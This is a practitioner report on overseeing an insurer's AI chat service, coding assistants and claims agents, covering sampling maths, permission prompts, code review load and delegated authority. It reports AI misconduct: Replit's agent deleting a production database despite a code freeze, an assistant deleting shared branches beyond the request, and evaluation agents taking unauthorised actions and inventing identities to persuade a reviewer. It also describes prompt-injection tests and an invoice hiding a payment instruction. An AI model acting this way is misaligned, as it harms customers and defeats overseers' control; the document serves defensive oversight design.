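Vetting messages makes sense for a new agent with few visitors. If each of the insurer's conversations contains four customer messages and a trained employee needs 15 seconds for each, vetting would take about 167 hours a day, or 21 people on eight-hour shifts. Customers would wait for every reply, and those writing at night would wait until morning. IMDA says that continuous human oversight of everything agents do becomes impractical at scale, and Stability expects to drop the vetting as Howard becomes safer and more reliable. The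 published case doesn't include how many messages staff held back or what standard Howard must meet before the vetting ends. Somebody should set that standard beforehand, since it will be tempting to stop when the work becomes tedious.

Having employees screen messages for attacks is costly, and it also lets through the innocent questions that lead to the insurer's most expensive errors, like the one from the woman with the damp patch. When there are many messages, the insurer can use software to screen them for attacks and limit how many each visitor may send, and have its employees check the answers.

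### How many conversations to read

Suppose the chat service gives a seriously wrong answer in 0.5% of conversations. How many should the insurer read to find out? If a fault occurs in a share *p* of conversations, the chance that *n* conversations chosen at random contain no fault is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the insurer needs that figure to fall to 5%:

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) / ln(0.995) ≈ 597.6

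The insurer therefore has to read 598 conversations, which takes about 20 hours at two minutes each. Two or three people could do this in a day, but with wrong answers in 0.5% of 10,000 daily conversations, about 50 customers will have received one on the day the reviewers find their first example. If the insurer reads 598 conversations a week instead, about 350 customers will have received one.

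The formula also assumes that a reviewer recognises every fault she sees. Wrong answers from a language model usually read well, and a reviewer who has only the transcript will miss many of them. If she notices half, the insurer must review 1,197 conversations for the same 95% chance. Giving her the current policy wording and the documents the service used for each answer will probably help more than doubling the sample.

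If the reviewers find nothing in 598 conversations, the true rate of bad answers could still be close to 0.5%, or nearly 50 a day. To be reasonably sure of seeing a fault that occurs once in 10,000 conversations, they would have to read about 30,000, or three days' traffic. Random sampling is a poor way to find rare but dangerous replies, such as one that tells someone to stay in a house with a gas leak. The insurer should test for these before launch and use software to search every transcript for subjects such as gas leaks.

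Faults also cluster, which makes them easier to find. Suppose all 50 of the day's wrong answers come from the 200 conversations about leaks, because of the outdated summary. A quarter of those conversations are then wrong, and reading 11 of them at random would give a better than 95% chance of finding a wrong answer. But the insurer has to know to look at leaks. Changed documents, customer complaints and topics on which customers keep asking for a person are good hints, so the insurer might spend half its reading time on a random sample and half on topics it has reason to suspect.

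A reviewer who finds a bad answer needs the authority to suspend the chat service's answers on that topic at once, without waiting for the head of customer service. The company then has to trace the other customers who received the same answer and report the incident internally.

### Handing a conversation to a person

A handover works only if the service detects when one is needed. The simplest trigger is a customer asking for a person, which an always-visible button handles better than a model that has to interpret the request. Other triggers should include a complaint, a dispute about a refused claim, a question outside the permitted topics, a request for a decision on a particular loss, and the same question asked a third time. Signs of danger or distress should take priority over everything else. The insurer shouldn't rely on the model to flag its own uncertainty, since a model can give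 wrong answers that sound confident. Where possible, the insurer should write the triggers into ordinary software.

The employee who takes over a chat needs the full transcript and the documents behind the answers, and needs to know whether the customer has proved her identity. A short summary saves time, but it may repeat the model's mistake if the same model writes it. The transcript should also mark anything the service said about cover or money, because the employee may have to withdraw it. The employee should withdraw it explicitly, because a customer who is only given the right answer has two answers from the same company and may prefer the first.

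The employee who receives handovers also needs the authority to correct the chatbot's mistakes. Moffatt reached people at Air Canada who understood the problem well enough to note that the chatbot needed an update. But they apparently couldn't or wouldn't refund the fare, and a complaint about a few hundred dollars became a case that lawyers still discuss. At the insurer, the employee might have authority to settle losses of up to €500 caused by a wrong answer, with a named manager available for anything larger.

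The triggers for handing a conversation to a person determine how many staff are needed. Suppose 4% of conversations, or 400 a day, go to a person and take nine minutes each. That is 60 hours of work, or ten people if each spends six hours of a shift in conversation. But demand varies through the day. If 60 of the 400 arrive between five and six in the evening, they bring nine hours of work in that hour, and nine employees would have no slack. The number of conversations handed over could triple after a storm.

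Strict rules about promises add to this load. If 30% of conversations concern cover and the service had to hand over every one, the insurer would need about 75 people for those alone. If a manager insists on that rule without enough staff, customers will face a long queue and either go back to the chatbot or give up. Approved explanations of policy wording reduce the number of staff needed, so policy owners have good reason to write those explanations carefully.

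The service should tell customers out of hours that no person is available, say when one will be, and take a number for a call back. Suppose a quarter of the day's handovers arrive overnight. The staff then start the morning with 100 customers and 15 hours of work, so even ten people need an hour and a half to clear the backlog before they take anyone new. They can therefore promise to call before noon, but not first thing in the morning. The service should give the number of a staffed emergency line for problems such as a burst pipe overnight, and give the public emergency number first for anything that threatens life. The insurer could also narrow the permitted topics at night, since nobody is there to correct a mistake. Whoever is on duty must be able to switch the service off.

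### Telling customers that they are talking to an AI system

Article 50(1) of the AI Act requires the provider of a conversational system to build in the AI notice. The provider is the insurer if it builds the chat service itself, or the vendor if the insurer buys a finished one. Either way, the insurer should check the notice on its own website before launch. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain in detail what counts as a valid notice. They aren't binding but are meant to guide the authorities that enforce the duty.

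Customers must get the notice no later than their first interaction. The European Commission accepts a plain label such as "You are interacting with an AI system" or an opening message to the same effect. It rejects several things that companies commonly do:

- mentioning AI only in the terms and conditions
- calling the system an "assistant" and leaving it at that
- a general line such as "Services on this website use AI"
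- a technical statement that the system uses large language models, with no explanation of what that means for the user

On the telephone, a tone isn't enough by itself, and the system has to say in words that it is an AI.

An insurer doesn't have to give the notice where it is obvious that the customer is dealing with an AI, but it shouldn't plan to rely on this exception. The European Commission interprets the exception as covering only cases where there is almost no doubt, and says a help-desk chatbot doesn't qualify if customers may think a person is writing the replies. If the service is open to the general public, the notice also has to work for elderly customers, children and people with disabilities.

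One prominent notice is probably enough for most services, but the European Commission expects periodic reminders where people are more likely to be misled, such as in insurance and complaints handling. The insurer should therefore repeat the notice in long conversations, and certainly before explaining what a policy covers. The system must also disclose that it is an AI if a customer asks or seems confused about this. People stop noticing reminders that appear too often, so the insurer should place them where a mistake would matter.

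The need for an AI notice can change when an employee takes over a chat. A message needs no notice if an employee acting as the customer's main contact has properly reviewed and sent it, even if software drafted it. The notice is still required if an employee could step in but doesn't, and the European Commission warns companies not to use that possibility to avoid it. The chat window should therefore show the customer when a person takes over and when the AI system resumes.

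### Companion services and the right to a person

The European Commission also wants reminders for AI companions, which people use for company or emotional support, in this case because users may become attached to or dependent on them. A customer service reviewer reads a conversation and checks whether the answer was right. With a companion, each reply may be harmless while the user, over several months, stops seeing friends, so the reviewer has to look for patterns across many conversations. Useful evidence for companions includes hours of use and how the service responds when somebody mentions suicide.

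Lawmakers outside Europe have also written rules for this kind of service. California's SB 243 concerns companion chatbots, and China's rules on human-like interaction services have been in force since July 2026. An ordinary insurance chatbot is a different product, but new features can turn it into something close to a companion. An insurer might, for example, give it a name and a long memory, and have it ask a recently widowed customer every evening how she is feeling. Whoever approves permitted topics should treat such a change as a new launch and have a lawyer check it against the legal definitions in each place where the company has customers.

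Article 50 entitles customers to know that they are talking to a machine, but not to talk to a person instead. That right would have to come from other law. An insurer with customers in Spain, for example, should check Spanish customer-service law before setting the staffing and opening hours of its handover desk.

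## Overseeing coding assistants

A wrong line of code from the insurer's coding assistant usually has to get past several people before it reaches customers, while a wrong answer from its chat service reaches a customer within seconds. The extra review helps only if each person knows what she is approving. "An engineer approved it" can mean that she let the assistant run a command on her laptop, accepted a colleague's change into the company's shared code, or agreed to release a new version to customers. Her approval of one of these doesn't cover the other two.

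### A command, a change and a release

The engineer who gave the assistant its task approves or refuses its commands while it works, such as installing a package, deleting a folder or contacting an outside website. She decides from a line or two of text, usually while doing something else. She can prevent harm that a command would cause immediately, such as lost files or a password sent to a stranger, but it is too early for her to judge the finished program.

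Requiring permission before a command runs is the only way to stop some mistakes by coding assistants. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a mistake by Claude Code, the AI company's coding assistant. A user asked it to "clean up old branches", which are parallel versions of the code. It wrote a command to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on the local machine. A colleague reviewing code the next day would not see the deletion.

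In code review, an engineer decides whether a change may enter the shared code. The change normally arrives as a pull request, a proposal that other engineers can read and comment on before anyone merges it. The reviewer should know the part of the software being changed. She sees the changed lines, a description and the test results, and can catch faulty logic, security holes and code that would be hard to maintain. The pull request doesn't show her what else the assistant did on her colleague's laptop.

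She can also miss errors that aren't about code. The rule that marked slow-leak claims as valid was tidy and passed its tests. The insurer could keep its coverage rules in separate files and set its code-hosting service to require approval from the owner of the policy wording whenever those files change. The policy owner could review a short list of examples with the software's current results, such as "burst pipe: pay" and "slow leak: pay", without reading any code, and would see at once that the second result is wrong.

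Release approval belongs to the person responsible for the service, who at the insurer might be the head of claims systems. She sees all the changes that will go live together, the results of tests on a realistic copy of the system, and the plan for returning to the old version. She is well placed to catch two changes that are harmless separately but conflict, a database change that nobody can reverse, or a release planned for the evening of a storm. She won't read every line of code, so she depends on the reviewers to catch other problems.

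Some companies release software automatically as soon as a change reaches the main version of the code. If the assistant can write directly to the main version, an engineer who permits one command makes all three decisions at once, and customers may have the new software a few minutes later. The insurer should therefore set the code-hosting service to reject any change to the main version that hasn't been reviewed. This hard limit works whichever assistant an engineer uses and however she has configured it.

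### What the products ask for

IMDA lists the default permission for each action by CodeBuddy, Tencent's coding assistant. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Claude Code used to ask the user to approve every file write and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). In the newer auto mode, a separate model, which Anthropic calls a classifier, makes most of these decisions instead.

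| Action | CodeBuddy's default | Claude Code in auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Reading files | No approval | No approval |
| Changing files | The user approves, for that session only | No approval inside the project folder; the classifier decides outside it |
| Running shell commands | The user approves, permanently for a project or command | The classifier decides, unless the user has a narrow rule allowing the command |
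| Fetching web pages | The user approves | The classifier decides |
| Using outside tools | Rules to allow, ask or deny, plus a trust check on each new connection | The classifier decides, unless the user has a narrow rule allowing the tool |

CodeBuddy's approvals for file changes expire, but its approvals for shell commands don't, although shell commands can do far more damage. An engineer who permanently approves a command that runs scripts may have approved whatever later scripts contain. Tencent partly addresses this with monitoring that can require a new approval when a familiar command looks suspicious. In IMDA's example, a developer has permanently allowed CodeBuddy to fetch a documentation page. When a later command fetches the same page but also writes an unexpected file, CodeBuddy can ask for approval again.

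CodeBuddy also explains complicated commands in plain language. In IMDA's example, it explains a database backup and notes that the original database will stay unchanged. That is useful, but an accurate explanation can still omit the reason to refuse a command. At an insurer, the larger worry would be that the backup puts a second copy of every customer's record in an unmonitored folder.

Claude Code's auto mode allows edits inside the project folder because engineers can inspect and undo them later. A classifier judges most other actions based on the user's messages and the proposed command. It doesn't receive the assistant's explanations, so a persuasive but wrong justification can't influence the result. Anthropic supplies more than twenty default blocking rules, which cover actions such as writing directly to the main version of the code, releasing to production and switching off logs.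 After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the decision goes back to the user.

Vendors can change defaults quickly. In March 2026, when auto mode was new, Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* reported that an administrator had to approve it before a team could use it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on its individual and team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. Within five months, team administrators who didn't want auto mode had to switch it off. Large corporate customers still had to opt in, and in October Anthropic said it would email their administrators before changing their default. Administrators can fix a default for the whole organisation or disable auto mode. The insurer should name the person who controls that setting, or the vendor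 will in effect decide how the company grants permission to run commands.

In both products, the person who set the task, or software acting in her place, gives permission to run commands. That is reasonable, since she knows best what she asked for. Whether she may also approve the resulting change depends on the code-hosting service. When GitHub launched its own coding agent in May 2025, it said that the developer who asks the agent for a change can't approve that change. Other combinations of assistant and hosting service may not have this restriction, so the insurer should test for it with a harmless change before relying on it.

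### How people answer permission prompts

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August 2026 figures. An earlier Anthropic post gave 93%. Most commands are routine and a careful person would approve them too, so a high rate doesn't prove carelessness. But the same users reject 39% of the plans it shows them before starting work. People seem more willing to disagree with a plan, which they can compare with what they wanted, than with one of a long series of commands.

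Many users also choose to see fewer permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules allow any code in a particular programming language to run, which is close to allowing anything. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips all permission checks. An organisation whose policy requires engineers to approve every command should check their settings files before telling an auditor that they do.

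People supervise coding assistants differently as they gain experience. In a study Anthropic published in February 2026, reported by The Decoder, new users let Claude Code run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions. After about 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Over the same range, the share of turns in which users interrupted it rose from 5% to 9%. Experienced users are therefore still paying attention, but they rely less on approving each action beforehand and more on interrupting the work. This suits work they can undo but does little against a command that deletes something within a second.

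Anthropic also ran a controlled test with 1,053 paid testers in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and allowed 6 that testers had refused. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

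This is strong evidence against relying on a stream of prompts, but it should be discounted somewhat. Anthropic sells the product and benefits when it runs for longer without interruption. The testers weren't protecting their own code, so they had less to lose than engineers working on theirs. The classifier also did worse on harder cases. Anthropic had earlier tested it on 52 real actions in which Claude Code had gone beyond what the user wanted, and it let 17% through. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't necessarily agreed to overwrite its history.

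Prompt injection is a separate danger. Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic commissioned, ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models it tested in auto mode. The success rate against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 5.83% in the comparable mode of OpenAI's assistant Codex. Anthropic notes that OpenAI has since released a new version, which could change the result. The Claude result should not be read as immunity, because after a separate exercise with the safety company Apollo Research, the classifier still missed 7% of attacks designed to find weaknesses, down from 12%.

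For the insurer, the time spent on prompts matters as well as their quality. If each of its 120 engineers answers 100 prompts a day at ten seconds each, they spend about 33 hours a day in total, and 97% of their answers are "yes". An automated check is probably the better choice for ordinary work on a machine that holds no customer data or production passwords. The engineers can then give proper attention to plans and to the few commands that affect something outside their own project. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude Code's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

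### The database that Replit's agent deleted

In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit, a company whose service builds software from plain-language requests, deleted a customer's production database. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) cites the case as an example of an irreversible error with large consequences. The customer, the software investor Jason Lemkin, said the agent did this despite a code freeze he had declared, meaning that nothing was to change. Replit's chief executive afterwards promised to separate development and production databases automatically.

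The code freeze was an instruction to a model, and the software didn't enforce it. Code review and release approval wouldn't have helped, because the agent was acting directly on live data rather than proposing a change to a program. Command permission might have stopped the deletion if the agent had asked for it and the customer had read the request carefully. Judging by Anthropic's testers, command permission would have been a poor final safeguard.

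Replit's remedy was the right one, since an assistant can't delete a database it can't reach. At the insurer, engineers should work on a test database of invented customers, and the assistant should have no password for the real one. Backups need separate protection, because an assistant that can delete both the data and its backup can make the loss permanent. Somebody should check these limits by telling the assistant to reach the live database from an ordinary engineer's laptop and confirming that the attempt fails. The test is worth repeating whenever the company connects a new tool.

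### How experienced developers check the work

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervise coding agents. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and most had at least seven years of programming experience. The study describes what skilled, well-equipped developers said they did. It doesn't measure how common each practice is, and the assistants have improved considerably since then.

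Developers did much of their supervision before the agent wrote anything. They restricted what it could delete, wrote standing instructions about the project, agreed on a plan with it and split large jobs into pieces they could test separately. They rarely watched it work. Some found that correcting an agent halfway through didn't help, and one preferred to stop it, rewrite the request and start again.

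They did most of their checking afterwards, and how closely they checked depended on the job. One developer read and approved every line of code that went into a larger system, because colleagues would rely on him to know exactly how it worked. Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype needed only for a demonstration. That is sensible for a prototype, but a company should review the code again, as if it were new, when somebody proposes releasing it to customers.

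The developers also treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done, and passing tests as proof that the code was correct. These shortcuts save a lot of time, but neither would have exposed the problem with the insurer's slow-leak rule. A reviewer can do better by writing two or three test cases herself from the original policy before she looks at the assistant's tests.

Several developers said that unfamiliar code took longer to understand, even when the change was very small. After requesting a correction, they felt they had to reread everything, because the agent might have altered other parts of the program too. A time budget that allows for one reading per change is therefore too low. The insurer could ask for each correction as a separate change that shows only what differs from the version the reviewer has already read.

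### What happens when changes double

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The study used 196,212 pull requests and the company's records of which coding tools each developer used and how much.

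Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, the average rose from 21.2 pull requests per active developer per month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI alone doesn't account for this increase. To estimate its effect, the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use the tools with the change over the same months among colleagues whose use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. They are more confident that it increased output than they are of the exact size, because developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them.

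The company's total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to review.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

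With these shares, an organisation that went from 120 to 240 changes a day would see changes with a written human comment rise from about 47 to about 50 a day, and changes with no human review rise from 13 to 77. People would do about as much thoughtful reviewing as before, while nearly all the additional changes would get only a silent approval or automated checks.

The damage this did is harder to measure. He and colleagues found no increase in the share of changes that developers later reversed, and no sign that bug fixes followed AI-written changes unusually often. That is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But these measures would miss a security hole that nobody had found yet, and they would miss the insurer's 140 wrong payments a week until somebody noticed and undid the change that caused them. The company studied paid for AI tools without a spending limit and had many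 new code projects, so other organisations may see a smaller increase in output and a smaller problem with review.

Evidence from open-source software is mixed. The more cautious of two studies, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), examined 2,135 code projects from 224 organisations and counted a change as reviewed if someone other than its author had formally reviewed it. About 80% of changes without signs of AI use were reviewed. The rate for changes with such signs was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor. The gap may therefore have more to do with who uses AI heavily than with how reviewers treat AI-written code.

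*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person with AI help closed without an explicit review. Those from people with little ownership of the code went through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members, while the reverse was true of changes written without AI help. Engineers working in an unfamiliar part of the system are the most likely to miss the assistant's mistakes, so someone who knows that part well should review their changes, however polished they look.

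### The insurer's extra sixty hours

Suppose the insurer's 120 engineers used to produce 120 changes a day and now produce 240, and each change takes 30 minutes to review. Total review time rises from 60 hours a day to 120. If every engineer could review every change, each would spend an hour a day on review instead of half an hour, which is manageable. But if only 30 engineers know the claims and pricing software well enough to review it, each of them goes from two hours a day to four. They are also likely to be the people everyone else needs for advice.

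Changes may become larger as well as more numerous. At the company in the study by He and colleagues, the median pull request went from 35 changed lines to 61. If reading time increased in proportion, the insurer's 30 minutes per change would become about 52, and reviewing its 240 daily changes would take about 209 hours. That would be an hour and three-quarters a day for each of the 120 engineers, or seven hours for each of the 30. Nobody reviews carefully for seven hours a day, so the reviewers would start to skim.

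The head of engineering has to decide what to give up before reviewers, rushed at the end of the week, decide for her. The following is one possible division of the 240 changes, with illustrative figures.

| Kind of change | Changes a day | Review | Hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money, cover, personal data or access rights | 48 | An expert reviewer for an hour | 48 |
| Other changes to live software | 120 | Any qualified colleague for 20 minutes | 40 |
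| Internal documentation and prototypes | 72 | Automated checks; a person reads 7 at random for 20 minutes each | About 2 |

The total is about 90 hours, a quarter less than the 120 needed to give every change half an hour, and the risky changes get twice as much time as before. But the saving depends on putting each change in the right row. The software should choose the row based on the files the change touches, because an engineer in a hurry could describe a change to the payment rules as "tidying up". A change that touches files in two rows should get the stricter review.

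If even 90 hours is too much, the insurer must limit how many changes enter the queue. It could allow each engineer only three unreviewed changes at a time, so that she must help clear the queue before asking the assistant for more. This will annoy people, particularly if management has promised to double output. A company that measures success by merged changes should also report how many had a proper human review, or engineers will be rewarded for adding to the queue and have no reason to shorten it.

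Automated reviewers can do some of the work, such as looking for known security mistakes and missing tests, but they shouldn't supply the only approval for the 48 risky changes. An automated reviewer working from the same outdated summary as the assistant would have missed the error about slow leaks being covered. Towards the end of the study period, the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval. An organisation that wants to do this should have a named person approve the list of files that qualify, because changes to those files can reach the shared code without anyone reading them.

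### Who may approve whose work

Separation of duties, a principle much older than the EU's AI Act, applies to the insurer's ordinary software changes. It means that nobody should be able both to make an important change and to be the only person who approves it. Companies use it to prevent fraud and mistakes, which is why the clerk who enters a supplier's bank details usually can't also release the payment. The AI Act has no rule on who must approve these software changes, but insurers in the EU also have to follow the Digital Operational Resilience Act. Its technical rules call for financial firms to keep those who approve a software change independent of those who request it and carry it out, whether a person or an AI system wrote the code.

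A rule against people approving their own changes can leave a loophole when a coding assistant opens the pull request. Many code-hosting services can stop a pull request's author from approving it, but if the assistant has its own account, the service may list the assistant as the author. The engineer who asked for the change can then approve it herself. The company should treat her as the author whichever account opened the pull request. The assistant still needs its own identity so that the records show what it did, and each change should name the person who asked for it.

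A second assistant doesn't solve the problem either. An engineer who runs one assistant to write the code and another to review it still controls both. She could rerun the review until the code passed, perhaps in good faith, because she was sure the first objection was wrong. Automated review can inform an independent reviewer but can't replace one.

The same separation should apply to settings. An engineer who writes a rule that lets the assistant run commands without asking grants herself an exemption. That may be fine for a prototype. For any project with access to customer data or live systems, a different person should approve the exemption, and the organisation's central settings should prevent engineers from bypassing that approval. IMDA says that either each user or the organisation can set CodeBuddy's defaults, and it recommends stricter approval for projects with access to secrets,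 sensitive data or production infrastructure. A company that leaves those settings to each user cannot be sure that anyone follows the recommendation.

When only one engineer is on duty at night, the insurer could let her restore the last approved version of the software on her own, since colleagues have already reviewed it. For new code she should wake a second engineer, and both should explain the decision to the service's owner the next morning. If this happens every week, the insurer has a staffing problem and shouldn't relax the rule to solve it.

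Separation of duties requires a second person to approve a change but not to understand it, so a silent approval after ten seconds satisfies the rule. The reviewer of a risky change should therefore have to write one sentence about what it will do for customers and what she checked. If she wrote "Pays claims for slow leaks; compared with the policy summary", the owner of the policy wording would at least know where to look.

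### Introducing an assistant in stages

GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, rolled out its coding assistants in stages. According to IMDA, GovTech introduced Windsurf and GitHub Copilot's agent mode in October 2025 and added Claude Code in April 2026. Before the first launch, it tested for common failures and attacks and put technical controls in place.

In the first phase, only GovTech's own employees could use the assistants, because they were a small enough group to train properly. They could use the assistants only on systems that weren't critical infrastructure and held less data, and they couldn't connect them to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections. During this phase, GovTech built central logging, tested a list of permitted connections and had specialists attack its safeguards.

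The second phase was just beginning when IMDA published its account. It extends the assistants first to developers in other government agencies, then to outside vendors and contractors. Connections to outside tools also become available in steps, starting with the design tool Figma inside GovTech. Because the number of users and the number of tools don't both jump at once, it is easier to find the cause when something goes wrong.

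GovTech also found that constant approval requests were tiring its users, so it let them work in a sandbox, a closed-off area of the computer where the assistant can run some commands without asking because it can't easily affect anything else. This addresses approval fatigue better than telling people to concentrate harder. The order of steps was sensible, but IMDA reports no figures for errors or incidents in either phase, so it's unclear how much harm the steps prevented.

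The insurer could begin with 20 engineers and its internal reporting tools, with no outside connections and no production passwords. After two months, the head of engineering would compare the results with limits she had written down beforehand. She might require that a person has reviewed every change to live software, that reviewers spend no more than 90 minutes a day on reviews, and that the assistant has failed to reach the live database in every deliberate test. If reviewers are already spending two hours a day, adding the other 100 engineers will lengthen the queue, so she should fix the reviewing first. The claims software should come last, once the owner of the policy wording is a required approver.

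## Overseeing workflow automation agents

An engineer usually has a chance to catch a coding assistant's mistake before merging the pull request, but a wrong payment by the insurer's claims agent goes out at once. Oversight of such an agent depends mostly on deciding in advance how much authority it gets and which actions it must stop and ask about.

### Delegating authority to an agent

A manager can tell a new claims handler to "deal with the small ones" and rely on her to ask what counts as small. An agent may guess instead, so whoever delegates to it has to be exact. The insurer's director of claims might set these terms, all illustrative:

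| Term | What the director sets |
|---|---|
| Identity | An account of its own, which no employee and no other agent uses |
| Task | Paying home-insurance claims for water and storm damage |
| Limit | Claims under €500; a handler approves anything larger |
| Expiry | Three months after the grant |
| Source of the authority | The director, who may approve home claims up to €50,000 herself |

If the agent logged in as one of the handlers, the records would show her making 800 payments overnight, and the insurer couldn't suspend the agent without locking her out too. IMDA recommends giving each agent a unique, cryptographically verifiable identity tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent. The log should also record in what capacity the agent acted. When it works through the queue, it uses its own permissions, but when a handler asks it to look something up, it should see only the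 files that handler may see. The insurer will also need a central register of its agents and their owners.

IMDA's rule is that people can't give an agent more access than they have. The director therefore can't let the agent pay motor claims, because she has no authority over them. Without this rule, an employee could get around her spending limit by setting up an agent with a higher one. In practice, the agent should get far less access than the director has, since it needs only enough for the task.

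An expiry date matters because a grant can outlast the reasons for it. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems* points out that a person who loses her authority halfway through a task stops, whereas an agent with no way to escalate carries on. If the director leaves the company, the software should suspend every grant she made until her successor renews it. The passwords and tokens that open the payment system should expire much sooner than the grant, perhaps after a few minutes or a single payment, so a stolen one is almost useless.

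According to IMDA, most ordinary access software assumes one user with fixed permissions and works poorly for an agent that serves several people or starts other agents. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources and proposed that any consequential action by an agent should be traceable to a person, stay within what that person delegated, and be open to challenge by that person afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably meet all three conditions.

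### How an agent ends up with too much authority

Suppose the claims agent receives a plumber's invoice for €6,000. Another agent pays the insurer's regular suppliers and has a limit of €20,000. The claims agent forwards the invoice with the message "please settle", and the supplier agent pays it because the request came from inside the company and the sum is below its limit. Each agent stays within its own permissions, but together they make a payment that the director has reserved for a handler.

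Computer scientists call this the confused deputy problem. An intermediary uses its own authority on behalf of somebody who doesn't have that authority. The remedy is that authority may shrink as it passes from one agent to the next but may never grow. The limit on any payment is then the lowest limit in the chain:

min(€500, €20,000) = €500

The payment software can apply this rule only if each request includes a record of everyone it came through, and a message like "please settle" has no such record. IMDA recommends that agents communicate in structured messages with fixed fields instead of free text. Surapani and colleagues add that software should check authority each time an agent uses a tool, because a broad credential issued at the start of a task can't show whether a particular payment is within its scope.

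People also create the problem by lending a broad credential for a narrow purpose. For example, a handler wants the agent to fetch one surveyor's report from her mailbox, so she gives it her password instead of forwarding the report. The password also lets the agent read all her other mail and write to customers in her name.

OpenClaw lends authority in this way by default. It is an open-source personal agent that people instruct through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Slack. IMDA's *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026) explains that the agent inherits the privileges of the account that installs it. Unless someone turns on its sandbox, it can open any file that user can open, including stored keys to other services. In a shared Slack channel, it may also accept instructions from anyone there. If the director of claims installed it, a trainee in the channel could ask it for a file that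 only the director may read.

Surapani and colleagues regard prompt injection as a variant of the same problem, in which an agent acts on untrusted text with the user's authority. With the plumber's invoice that contains a hidden instruction to pay, the chain of delegation is intact, because the director did authorise the agent to pay claims. The fault lies in where the instruction came from. The payment software can help prevent this by taking the account number from the customer's verified file and ignoring any in the documents she sends.

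The insurer has less control when the other agent belongs to someone else. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes between agents controlled by one organisation, agents from several organisations that share rules, and agents that meet on the open internet. It warns that failures can arise between agents, beyond the reach of any single organisation's controls. If the claims agent negotiates repair prices with a builder's agent, the insurer can't inspect the builder's agent or switch it off. The insurer can limit what its own agent may agree to, treat every message from the other side as untrusted input, and settle by contract who pays for a mistake.

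### Which actions should stop for approval

IMDA suggests approval checkpoints for high-stakes, irreversible and unusual actions, and lets users add their own checkpoints. For the claims agent, refusing a claim is high-stakes even when the sum is small. A payment is hard to reverse once a customer has spent the money, so the insurer needs a threshold above which a handler reviews the payment before it goes out.

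Unusual actions are harder to define. The insurer should use rules that ordinary software can check rather than ask the model to stop "if something seems odd", because a manipulated or mistaken agent may find nothing odd. IMDA gives the example of a delivery route twice as long as the median. The claims software could stop a payment of more than twice the median for that kind of damage, a third payment to the same account in a week, or a claim made within days of the policy's start. If these rules catch 5% of the 800 smaller payments the agent makes each day, handlers get 40 extra requests, which is tolerable. At 30%, they would get 240 and would soon stop reading them.

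Approval can also be expensive. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70 to 75% of the variable running costs of a bank's customer-service agent, while the model's usage fees made up only 20 to 25%. MongoDB sells technology for such systems, and one agent is weak evidence about others, but the figures show why an organisation should know what each checkpoint is for. Pan also notes that a checkpoint may be worth keeping for accountability even if the approver rarely intervenes.

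### What an approval request must show

The handler should be able to decide from one screen. IMDA wants requests short and clear, with the risk stated, instead of long logs. A request for a €640 payment might show:

- the exact action: €640 to the customer's verified account, whose last four digits are on the screen
- the reason it stopped: above the €500 threshold
- the claim in a sentence, with the policy clause, the photographs and the invoice one click away
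- anything unusual, such as an earlier claim for the same ceiling
- what happens after yes, no or no answer, and whether anyone can undo it

The software should fill in the sum, the account and the clause from the company's own records, and label the agent's explanation as the agent's. Some evidence suggests this precaution is necessary. SC Media's *The API was built for applications*, a commentary, reports that agents built on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models took 19 unauthorised actions in 122 evaluation runs disclosed by Britain's AI Security Institute. In the most serious case, an agent wrote malicious code and invented online identities to persuade a human reviewer to approve it. No real harm followed, but an approver who sees only the agent's account of its proposal has little basis for refusing it.

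IMDA also suggests including a confidence score. The insurer should include one only after checking that payments marked "95% certain" are right about 95% of the time. Otherwise, the handler may approve payments because of a score that doesn't reflect how likely they are to be right.

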